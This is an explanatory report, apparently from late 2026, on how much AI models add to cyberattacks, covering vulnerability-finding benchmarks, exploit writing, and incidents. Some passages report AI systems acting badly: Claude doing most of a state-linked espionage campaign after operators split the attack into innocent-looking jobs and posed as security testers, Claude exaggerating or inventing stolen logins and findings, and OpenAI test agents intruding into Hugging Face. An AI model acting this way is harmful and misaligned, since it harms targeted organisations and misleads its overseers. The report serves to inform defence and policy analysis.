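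Outsiders can check these credits in public advisories, which makes them stronger evidence than a company's private count. They show that a specialist firm can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview, but the firm's staff and software also contributed, so they don't show that a small model can do so unaided. The tally also isn't a fair comparison of the tools, because neither company has said how much it spent searching each program.

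Stenberg, curl's lead developer, received the results of the Mythos scan without direct access to the model, and was unimpressed. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* calls the launch "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Epoch AI takes the small number of finds as a sign that earlier AI scanners were already good enough to catch most of what Mythos Preview could find in curl, though curl is so heavily audited that even a better tool would have little chance to stand out.

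### Whole codebases later in 2026

By August 2026, Semgrep had compared a Mythos model with open-weight models on four complete codebases. *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) covers one kind of flaw, in which a web application lets one user open another user's records because it doesn't check permission. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 examples. The benchmark measures recall, the share of these examples that a model finds, and precision, the share of the model's reports that are correct.

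| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |

These figures don't establish that Mythos is worse. It was available only inside an Anthropic security product that looks for many kinds of flaw at once. Semgrep also scored Mythos's findings with a language model and the others' with fixed matching rules. GLM 5.2's lead in recall is about three flaws. The figures show more firmly that an open-weight model costing $4.29 per run can search a whole codebase and be right roughly four times out of five, at least for this kind of flaw.

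Precision still varies between models. In a separate test, Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* reports a precision of 68% for Kimi K3, compared with 86% to 91% for the other models listed. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) tested 24 configurations on real code with the same scaffold and found that 5.5% to 34.5% of their security reports were false. Even at the highest of these rates, about two in three reports were correct, so these scans were far more usable than AISLE's April test on the repaired function suggests.

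Other claims of new discoveries are harder to assess. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reports zero-days found with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM 5.1, using a scaffold in which one agent decides which specialist agent to send next. GLM's Chinese developer, Z.ai, says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, some in the Linux kernel, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai announced this total on the day it presented a new model as a benefit to defenders, so the figure deserves the same caution as Anthropic's early counts.

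### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Fort argues that the advantage in AI security lies in the system around the model. Two tests support this view. In the Booz Allen test, a cheap scaffold brought a weak model up to about Mythos's level. In Semgrep's August benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol's recall varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds. But the recall of the models without Semgrep's own scaffold ranged from 6.7% to 38.2%, a factor of 5.7, so the choice of model mattered almost as much as the scaffold.

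In AISLE's own later benchmark, the model mattered more than the slogan suggests. For *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's system had found in eight projects. They gave ten cheap models the right files and ran each model four times in a fixed scaffold. The best model found 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities and the weakest found 38. Adding a written briefing on each file raised the average success rate by only about two percentage points, and extra rounds of review also changed little. Each model found 12 to 20 more flaws in four runs than in one. But these comparisons varied only optional parts of the scaffold, so they can't show how the models would have done without one.

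The benchmark also shows that cheap models do worse on programs written in C, the language of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels. The typical model found only 31% of the flaws in C programs, compared with 81% in JavaScript programs. These scores are probably higher than they would be on a random sample, because AI systems had already found every flaw in the collection.

Scaffolds, the software surrounding a model, are easy to copy, which matters when judging a restricted release. AISLE has published its simple scanner, so attackers can use it too. A stronger model could still let more people carry out attacks if it needs less scaffolding and less of the expertise required to build it.

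### From a flaw to an exploit

Neither April replication produced an exploit, and Vidoc didn't try to write one. Fort told seven of the models he tested which protections were missing and asked whether an attacker could exploit the FreeBSD flaw. All seven gave broadly sound answers. He then told them that the attack code was too large for the available space, a problem Mythos Preview had solved by splitting the code across 15 network requests. None of the small models suggested that, although several proposed other methods, which he didn't test. Fort accepts that this kind of inventive step may still separate Mythos Preview from cheaper models, and AISLE does not claim to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits.

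Some open-weight systems can not only describe a flaw but also produce inputs to trigger it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation with Open-Weight Models* (2026) presents one that found five previously unreported flaws. Three were memory leaks, which waste memory but don't by themselves give an attacker control. The system relied on specially trained models, and general-purpose models did substantially worse in their place.

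The gap in exploit writing was clearer in benchmarks. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests, most of them about building exploits, into one index. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave its partners scored about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because testers used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview. Even after GLM 5.2 did well at detecting flaws on Semgrep's benchmark, a practitioner named Dennison told SC Magazine UK that "Nothing open-weight is close" to Mythos at turning flaws into working exploits.

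Skill at writing exploits also helps with finding flaws, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why Mythos Preview's users reported few false alarms. An attacker with a cheaper model can get some of the same benefit when looking for memory errors, since standard tools will confirm whether an input causes a crash, whichever model suggested it.

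## Attacks observed outside the laboratory

Attackers have used coding agents against real organisations since at least the middle of 2025. In most known cases the agents targeted known weaknesses, but worked faster and more persistently than people would. British officials saw such attacks rise markedly in the autumn of 2026. There is less evidence that criminals use AI to find unknown flaws. Google announced what it considered the first major case in May 2026. Nobody has a complete record of attacks, because AI companies see only the use of their own models and governments learn of an attack only if someone notices and reports it.

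### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that relied on Claude Code. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the operation, it banned the accounts it identified, notified the authorities and contacted affected organisations.

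The operators chose the targets and built a framework that split each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to be security professionals testing defences. Claude mapped the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, tried out stolen logins and sorted the data it took by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

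People made the decisions at three points: whether to move from studying a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen logins to go deeper into the network, and which data to take. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a way in and using it, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, the agent spent two to six hours on a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. An operator who needs ten minutes for a job that takes the agent two hours could in principle supervise a dozen jobs at once.

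The 80% to 90% figure describes how the work was divided between the AI and its human operators, which is a poor guide to who was responsible for the successes. For example, choosing a victim takes little time, but a bad choice can waste the whole effort. Anthropic inferred the figure from the pace and volume of requests, and only Anthropic has those records.

Claude also often exaggerated its findings and occasionally invented them. Some logins it claimed to have obtained did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Some checks can be automated, such as testing whether an exploit works, but a person has to judge whether a stolen document is valuable.

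Anthropic concludes that less experienced and less well-funded groups may now be able to attack on this scale. GTG-1002 is weak evidence for that, since Anthropic describes the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. In August 2025, the company had reported a case of data theft and extortion and warned of "vibe hacking", in which people with limited skills use AI for crimes that used to require an expert. But people directed those intrusions much more closely, so the evidence for great autonomy and the evidence for unskilled attackers come from different cases.

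### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Many security researchers outside Anthropic were unconvinced. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their objections. Kevin Beaumont, one of the researchers, wrote, “The threat actors aren't inventing something new here.” Others said that agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks without human input, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old tools did.

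Later evidence has weakened the objection about multi-step tasks. In tests by Mamun and colleagues, some models from late 2025 completed a multi-step attack when given an expert's plan. GTG-1002's operators gave Claude similar direction, so Anthropic's description is at least technically plausible. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could complete a multi-step attack on an undefended simulated network without such help.

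Beaumont's point has held up better, and Anthropic largely agrees with it. The company reports that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that security testers already use. It worries that such attacks will spread because they need nothing special, while its critics answer that defenders already know how to deal with these tools. Both can be right, since an organisation that maintains its defences faces little that is new, even if neglected ones face many more attempts.

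The critics were also unimpressed that the attackers succeeded against only a few of their dozens of targets. If "a handful" means five, the attackers got into about one target in six. Without a comparable figure for spies who work by hand, it is impossible to tell whether Claude raised or lowered their success rate. Even a modest rate may be worthwhile if each attempt takes only minutes of an operator's time.

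Anthropic's lack of detail is harder to defend. It did not name the victims or explain how it detected the attacks and connected them to China, so outsiders had almost nothing to check. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that the country does not support hacking, but this is weak evidence because he would be expected to say so either way. DeepLearning.AI suspects that AI companies promote their products by stressing the harm those products could do. Companies do have that incentive, but Anthropic was also admitting that attackers had used prompts to get its own product to help them, which makes its safeguards look weak.

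### Criminals with an unknown flaw

On May 11, 2026, Google announced that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to discover a previously unknown software flaw, or zero-day. The group planned to exploit the flaw on a large scale, according to Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026). Google called this the first case of its kind. The case is more worrying than GTG-1002 in that no patch exists for a zero-day.

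The announcement is evidence that criminals can obtain a zero-day with AI's help, but it concerned a planned attack, so it does not show how much damage they could have done with it. They might also have found or bought a similar flaw without AI. Investigators can rarely tell from an exploit how its author discovered the flaw, so they could easily have missed earlier cases, and "first" means the first that Google recognised.

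Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cybersecurity official now at the security company Halcyon, told Reuters in May 2026 that most threats still did not rely on AI at all. Ransomware gangs, which typically lock a victim's files and demand payment, were already completing attacks in under an hour. AI can't save much time on an attack that fast, but it could make a bigger difference by letting the same gang attack more victims or letting less capable gangs work as fast as the best ones.

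### Hundreds of agents against one company

METR reported in August 2026 that in July, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It said about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

Hundreds of agents took part in the intrusion, a single attack on a real company, Hugging Face. This is the best evidence so far that the "armies" in the warnings are more than a figure of speech. However, the number of agents is a poor measure of what each contributed. A few may have done most of the useful work while the others repeated it, as would be expected if copies of a model tend to have the same blind spots. To find out what the extra agents added, testers would have to compare the result with attacks by 7 agents and by 70 under the same conditions.

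The intrusion is much weaker evidence about what outside criminals could do. OpenAI had its own models and the computing power to run them in large numbers. A gang would need access to a comparable model, money to run hundreds of copies of it, and a way past the developer's safeguards. It would then have to profit from the intrusion. The incident shows more directly that a developer's own tests can cause a real attack. OpenAI changed its training and release plans afterwards.

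### The attacks of autumn 2026

The best-documented wave of criminal attacks used a much less advanced tool, ARTEX, a framework that lets AI agents probe an organisation's systems for weaknesses. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security tests. TechRadar's *European Commission says it was hacked by attackers using AI tools* reports that criminals soon adopted it. The developer objected and stopped publishing the code, but copies continued to circulate. The FBI said in a notice of November 13 that attackers had been using ARTEX against organisations around the world since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026).

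ARTEX's best-known reported victim is the European Commission, which detected an attack on October 22. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) reports that on November 19, spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed an "AI generated cyber campaign" that had misused a publicly available tool. He would not name the tool or say who was responsible. An EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, had linked the attack to ARTEX. CERT-EU had publicly warned on November 5 that attacks on the bodies it protects very probably involved ARTEX.

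Alexander Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026) cites reports that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation for more than ten days. Staff still received their salaries. The Commission had also taken several applications offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption is weak evidence of how far the attackers got. Regnier knew of no ransom demand and said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff "as a whole", which does not rule out a smaller breach.

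Britain's NCSC said on November 24 that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it did not say how large the rise was. It blamed ARTEX and similar frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap open models or with access they buy from illegal resellers, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* (2026) adds that the attackers breached some systems and made some services unavailable.

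None of the weaknesses was new. The agents mostly looked for easy openings such as default passwords, leaked credentials and misconfigured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. This approach is to be expected when each attempt takes little effort. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years because no skilled intruder had a reason to look for it. Because the openings were so basic, ordinary precautions would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

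The agency found the attacks noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future frameworks might be built for stealth. PYMNTS's *AI Cyberattacks Leave Businesses Less Time to Respond* reports that Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks, a security company, also saw agents exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that such attacks can leave telltale bursts of activity. These observations are biased because investigators can study only the attacks that somebody noticed, so any quiet attacks using agents are the least likely to be reported.

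The number of people using these frameworks is uncertain. Infrawatch, a cybersecurity intelligence firm, found 8,105 machines running such frameworks. Researchers at Censys found about 1,500 copies of ARTEX, and roughly a tenth of the machines hosting them were also running software common in attacks. Both counted installations, some of which belong to legitimate testers, and a single criminal's machine can attack many organisations.

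### Why the official counts are hard to read

The NCSC's annual figures appear to show the opposite of what one might expect if AI were already causing far more damage. CIR Magazine's *UK hit by four 'highly significant' cyber attacks a week* gives the figures from the 2025 review, when "nationally significant" incidents had more than doubled from 89 the year before. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* gives those from the next review, which covers September 2025 to August 2026.

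| NCSC annual review | Incidents it handled or supported | Nationally significant | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. A 61% fall in serious incidents would be remarkable in a year when models improved so quickly. In April 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the agency was still handling about four nationally significant incidents a week (The Record, *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week*, 2026). At that rate, Britain would have had about 120 between September and the beginning of April, compared with the 80 in the review for the whole year. The NCSC most likely changed its definition or its way of counting.

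Even with a constant definition, the numbers are too small to reveal a moderate change. If incidents occur independently at an average of 80 a year, the annual total typically varies by about nine through chance. If AI raised the average by a fifth, to 96, comparing two years' counts would often not show the increase, and a few large criminal groups starting or stopping work could hide it completely.

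The review also ended on August 31, just before the rise that the NCSC reported in November. When the agency published the review on November 3, officials said software companies were finding many more flaws. Linux kernel developers alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. But experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). This is consistent with the later statement about AI-assisted attacks, because the agents were mostly using old weaknesses, not the flaws that the new models had found.

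Other figures also show attackers using familiar methods. According to ITPro, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through a flaw in a public-facing application, a deceptive message, a remote-access service or the misuse of a valid account. All four were common long before coding agents. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* likewise notes that most successful attacks still depend on known vulnerabilities, weak credentials and tricking people.

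Software flaws seem to have become a more important way for attackers to get in. *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, cites a report by the telecommunications company Verizon in which software flaws accounted for 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. This is consistent with AI making exploitation easier, but a share can rise for other reasons. If 20 out of 100 breaches began with a flaw one year, and the next year those 20 stayed the same while the other 80 fell to 45, the share would also rise to about 31%. The percentages also don't measure how many of the attackers used AI.

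Counting the zero-days that attackers use would test the fear about new flaws more directly. But the count could include only those that somebody detects, and it would not normally show whether a person or a model had found them. A rise could also mean that defenders had become better at detecting them.

### How soon attackers use a flaw

Before Mythos Preview existed, the NCSC already expected AI to speed up attacks on known flaws. In May 2025, City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK’s national infrastructure* reported the NCSC's view that attackers needed only days to turn a newly discovered flaw into a weapon, and that AI could cut this to hours. The NCSC also judged that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly help attackers exploit known vulnerabilities, increasing attacks on systems without the latest fixes.

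Infosecurity Magazine reports that by December 2026 the NCSC's Peter Haigh was advising organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, not days, in response to AISI's Zero Energy test. This advice is a precaution based on what models can do in a laboratory, not a measurement of how fast criminals now work.

Such a measurement could also mislead. If it counts from the date a maker announces a flaw, any zero-day that attackers used before then has a negative time. A few more of those would lower the average even if nobody had become faster at writing exploits. The measurement would also leave out the weak passwords and faulty settings that agents exploited in the autumn, because those have no announcement date.

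### What a surge, or its absence, can prove

Reports of AI attacks can rise because there are more attacks or because victims get better at recognizing the use of AI. Suppose attackers use AI in 1,000 intrusions a month, and victims notice half of them but identify the AI in only a tenth of those, producing 50 reports. If official warnings teach victims what traces to look for, and they then identify AI in half the cases they notice, the number of reports rises to 250 even though the number of attacks hasn't changed.

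This may explain some of the autumn rise, but probably not all of it. ARTEX appeared in July, the FBI traced its misuse to August, and the NCSC dated the rise from September. This sequence is consistent with attackers adopting a new tool, and it began before CERT-EU and the FBI issued their warnings in November. However, the NCSC's detection also improved. Enrolment in its Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to suspected compromises, grew by 52% in the year covered by its review, according to techUK.

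Many attacks never become public. The Commission did not disclose the attack on it for four weeks, until Politico reported it, and a private company that no journalist is watching may never disclose one. Spies have the most reason to avoid detection, since they usually want to keep their access. Agencies' counts therefore probably overstate the share of attacks by criminals who are easy to detect and understate the share by skilled intelligence services.

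In early November 2026, refrigerators and freezers at dozens of Belgian supermarkets warmed up, and the shops had to throw food away. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* mentions this suspected cyberattack and similar reports from hundreds of French supermarkets. Nobody had conclusively established the cause in Belgium or confirmed a link to the French cases, so counting these incidents as AI attacks would be guesswork.

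The role of AI is especially hard to establish when attackers use open-weight models. Anthropic could reconstruct what GTG-1002 did because the group used Anthropic's service, but someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer leaves the developer no record of what they did. The NCSC has seen Russian groups adapt open models to their needs, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. A developer's list of detected misuse can't include such groups unless they also use its service. The malware catalogue Malpedia links 37 tracked groups to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026, but that number depends partly on how hard Anthropic looks for misuse, and misuse includes more than hacking.

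A month without a surge in attacks is also too short to show whether a model is dangerous. In May 2026, a month after Mythos was released, Reuters reported that early fears about it were looking overstated. Few outsiders could use the model then, so few attacks with it would be expected whether or not it was dangerous. Attackers also need time to build a tool, share it and choose victims. With ARTEX, the first known misuse came one to two months after release, and the NCSC described a marked rise about four months after release.

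If models with Mythos Preview's skills were freely available for a year and attackers still made little use of new flaws, that would be good evidence that something other than access to capable models was limiting them, such as the work of choosing victims and collecting money. The autumn attacks don't resolve this question because they relied largely on cheap, widely available models. They do show that attackers still have plenty of useful tools when the strongest models are withheld.

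Researchers would still need to separate what AI added from what the same attackers would have done without it. The NCSC says that the tools these agents use give a typical attacker no new capability, but that the frameworks work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. The frameworks should therefore increase the number of organisations one group can attack more than the sophistication of each attack. The most useful evidence would come from counting the same groups' victims before and after they adopted an agent.

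## What experts dispute and what they agree on

Specialists draw very different conclusions from the same reports of AI attacks. About three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lusthaus (2026), in *Mythical Threats*, described two camps, the "hype merchants" and the sceptics, and noted claims that the release was a "nothingburger". Few experts quoted by journalists fit neatly into either camp. Most think the danger is real but disagree about who will use the new abilities, how soon, and whether Mythos Preview has much to do with it.

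### The case for a large change

Shlomo Kramer, who runs the network company Cato Networks, wrote in April that software agents could now do work that used to require elite specialists. The Star reported that he expected an immediate surge in discovered flaws and a "tsunami" of attacks using known and unknown ones. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike also feared a flood of new vulnerabilities. He thought attackers might put a tiny AI model inside malicious software so that they wouldn't have to program the software's actions in advance. Wendy Whitmore of Palo Alto Networks predicted "some sort of catastrophic attack" in 2026 connected to what AI agents can do.

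Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant and now heads Armadin, which builds agents that break into networks, had given more detailed reasons for such fears in late March. *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026) reports his argument that one attacker can create work for millions of defenders, and that speed makes this imbalance worse. An agent pursues hundreds of lines of attack at once, while a human intruder types a command and waits for the result. Mandia also said that Armadin's agents could get past endpoint protection in under an hour. He was describing his own company's product, and Irregular's later tests suggest less consistent success, as GPT-6 Astra managed only about half the evasion tasks.

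Alex Stamos, a former security chief at several large technology companies who now works for the startup Corridor, argued that each new generation of models might find hundreds more flaws in the same basic software. In that case, he argued, repairing them one by one would never make the software secure. People would have to rebuild much of it, and he saw nobody doing so. The history of OpenSSL gives this argument some support, since every advance in tools exposed old flaws in it.

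Stamos could consistently mock Anthropic's launch because his argument doesn't depend on Mythos Preview being exceptional. He compared the company's cute cartoons about dangerous products to the Manhattan Project announcing the nuclear bomb in a comic strip. David Sacks, an investor who heads President Trump's council of technology advisers, similarly said the world had to take the threat seriously but accused Anthropic of a history of scare tactics.

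### Practitioners and doubters

Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) collected more measured reactions in May. Isaac Evans, who runs Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but thought policymakers' response went beyond what anyone knew about its real-world effects. An unnamed researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years". The hard part was checking the reports, deciding which mattered most, and fixing the flaws without breaking anything.

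But the same researcher also said that Mythos Preview needed less detailed instructions than earlier models, so people with less skill could get results from it. Anthony Grieco, security chief at Cisco, stressed that an organisation still needed enough computing power and a rigorous scaffold to use the model fully. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected that barrier to fall quickly. The interviews therefore support the view that no surge was imminent in May, but they give little reason to think the danger would stay small.

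Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, questions whether Mythos Preview was a leap over earlier models. He notes that GPT-4 had exploited 87% of a set of known flaws in a 2024 study, and that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days. On a well-known security benchmark, Opus 4.6 scored 66.6% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, which he considers solid incremental progress. That is a fair reading of one score, but the same figures mean that Mythos Preview failed about half as often. His view is harder to reconcile with the ExploitGym results, in which Mythos Preview exploited about ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6.

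Newport also relies on a round-up of doubts by Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies' claims. Marcus is right that the Firefox exploits worked only with common protections switched off. He also cites the chief executive of Hugging Face, who reported that small open-weight models had recovered much of Mythos Preview's analysis. Newport adds Fort's FreeBSD experiment as a further finding, but a reader objected in the comments that the Hugging Face executive had been quoting that experiment. If so, Newport counted one replication twice. The models in Fort's experiment were given only the vulnerable function.

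After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could create a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, capable of taking over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's NCSC, as saying this was "not a credible warning". Martin complained that Amodei had not explained how the agents would break in, how the botnet would survive, or how it would escape the police. Amodei would need to explain these steps before anyone could estimate how likely his scenario is.

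Matt Tait, who used to work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, answered the related fear that a model could copy itself across the internet. He pointed out that the best models need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. This is a strong objection to that fear, but it matters much less for criminals who use a model through an ordinary account, because the model never has to leave the data centre.

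### One quarrel, several questions

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Kramer and Meyers were talking largely about finding flaws, while Evans was talking about what attackers would achieve with them. By early November there was evidence for both views, since software makers were fixing far more flaws but British experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

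The speakers also have different attackers in mind. Stamos feared that once Chinese open-weight models caught up with the American ones of March, every 19-year-old in St Petersburg would have the abilities of an elite vulnerability researcher. Nadya Bliss, a co-author of a report for the US National Academies, has a similar concern. ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) quotes her as saying that a sophisticated attack used to need a fairly sophisticated attacker. Intelligence services already employ skilled attackers, so they stand to gain less in skill than in the number of operations they can run. Evidence that AI adds little to the best hackers' abilities therefore wouldn't refute Stamos or Bliss.

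Experts also differ on timescale. Amodei spoke of months, and Stamos of two or three years of upheaval. Galvin (2026), in *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks*, summarises the National Academies report's conclusion that AI will raise the risks at first but could strengthen security in the long run, given investment and coordination. Someone who says that attackers are gaining and someone who expects defenders to win may therefore agree, but be describing different periods.

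Newport treats the long history of AI hacking as a reason for calm. But if models have had some of these abilities since 2024, the danger may have been growing for two years before the public noticed. The security company TrendAI expects criminals in 2027 to hand whole intrusions to AI systems that coordinate existing tools instead of inventing new techniques. IT-Online's *Security threats to look out for in 2027* (2026) illustrates this forecast with an FBI case in which ARTEX took an attacker from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Such an attack can be more dangerous than earlier ones even if it uses no new technique.

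### Who gains from which answer

If Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, as rumours in April suggested, it had an extra reason to welcome people being impressed by its model. Kramer, Whitmore, Meyers and Mandia all work for security companies, which also benefit from alarm. CrowdStrike and Cisco had a further reason to speak well of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, because as partners they got a tool their competitors lacked. But they could use the model, which most of the sceptics could not.

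The sceptics have interests of their own. Evans's Semgrep and Fort's AISLE sell rival tools. Sacks was advising an administration at odds with Anthropic. According to Reuters, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, even as other parts of the government pressed for access to its model. Newport and Marcus don't sell security products, but both write for an audience that values scepticism about AI companies.

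People on both sides have something to gain, so pointing out their motives does not settle much. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are more useful. Evans's admission that a competitor had made a real advance deserves more weight than Kramer's enthusiasm, and so does Stamos's mockery, since his own company works on AI security. *OpenAI, 100+ Firms Warn AI Cyberattacks Could Surge Within Months* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a warning from more than 100 organisations that AI could speed up attacks faster than defenders can respond. A list that long can look more impressive than it is, because organisations that endorse a common message may not have reached the same estimate independently.

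### Surveys and forecasts

For *Behind the Curtain*, the journalists VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, AI, business and cybersecurity, from enthusiasts to fierce critics. All of them expected attacks to be constant and highly disruptive over the next 18 months. This unanimity is striking, but the reporters chose whom to ask, and "highly disruptive" could mean a day without online banking or something far worse.

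In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel whether an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median AI expert gave this a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave it 70% (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). Both groups gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough estimate of 16% by then. The panel most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, so the figure for cyberattacks alone must be lower.

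The hedge fund Bridgewater is far more pessimistic. Attar and Habib (2026) write in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* that the fund manages its money assuming a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing attack" within a year. If that yearly risk continued for four years, the chance of at least one such attack would be about 80%. Bridgewater may have a smaller event in mind than the institute's panel did, or the attacks between June and November may have justified a large revision. Because Bridgewater invests on its forecast, it loses money if the forecast is wrong, which is a good incentive for accuracy, but it can also profit when other investors come to share its fears.

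The institute's panel also forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans report to the FBI. These losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Both forecasts imply slower annual growth (about 14% and 22%) than the roughly 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. Many panellists also expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to be a main cause of future losses, so the forecast is a poor measure of how much they fear coding agents.

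*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had worked or still worked for the US government. The respondents were optimistic about AI in cyber defence but expected it to favour attackers first. They saw speed of response as the biggest gap in defences against AI threats. Some 72% ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three AI threats to the country, but that category covers much more than hacking. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for caution about AI, supported the survey. The survey closed on July 15, just before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so the answers don't reflect that news.

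Only one of these systematic forecasts has reached its deadline. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in 19 large countries before July 1, 2026. The 67 forecasters' final estimate was 4%, and no such attack happened. That estimate is weak evidence of forecasting skill because it dates from the last days before the deadline. The outcome is more informative, since an outage of just two hours could have counted. But someone also had to publicly attribute the attack to a state, which can take months or never happen.

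### The spring forecasts in December

| Forecast from March or April 2026 | Time allowed | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whitmore: a catastrophic attack connected to AI agents | End of 2026 | Not fulfilled, with a few weeks left |
| Kramer: a surge in discovered flaws, then in exploitation | "Immediate" | Discovery yes, exploitation only in part |
| Stamos: sophisticated exploits on demand | September 2026 to March 2027 | Yes in laboratories, unclear among criminals |
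| Mandia: a "perfect storm for offense" | One to two years | Too early to judge |

Whitmore did not define "catastrophic", which makes her forecast hard to score. But no documented AI attack had come near the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold, and in late November the leaders who spoke to VandeHei and Allen thought the worst was still to come. Most of that month's well-known outages, including one that grounded air travel, seem to have come from attempts to secure systems, not from attacks.

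The evidence for Kramer's wave of exploitation is mixed. Attar and Habib report that attackers' use of zero-days roughly doubled after the first open-weight models with strong hacking skills appeared, and that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from a month to 11 days. Neither figure isolates AI's contribution, and the rise in zero-days alone could have lowered the average.

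Three reported attacks were serious, but none was a national catastrophe. *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, an enikos.gr summary of a Washington Post article, relays the FBI's account of two attacks carried out with ARTEX. In one, hackers stole the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In the other, they broke into a cloud backup provider and used its connections to customers to try to enter more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 environments. David Kennedy, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, described a third attack, in which more than 30 agents took 14 minutes to overwhelm a company's defences, steal its data and lock its files for ransom. That attack resembles what Mandia described in March.

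ARTEX also differs from the weapon Meyers imagined, which would carry a small model inside the malicious software. ARTEX connects hacking tools to existing models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

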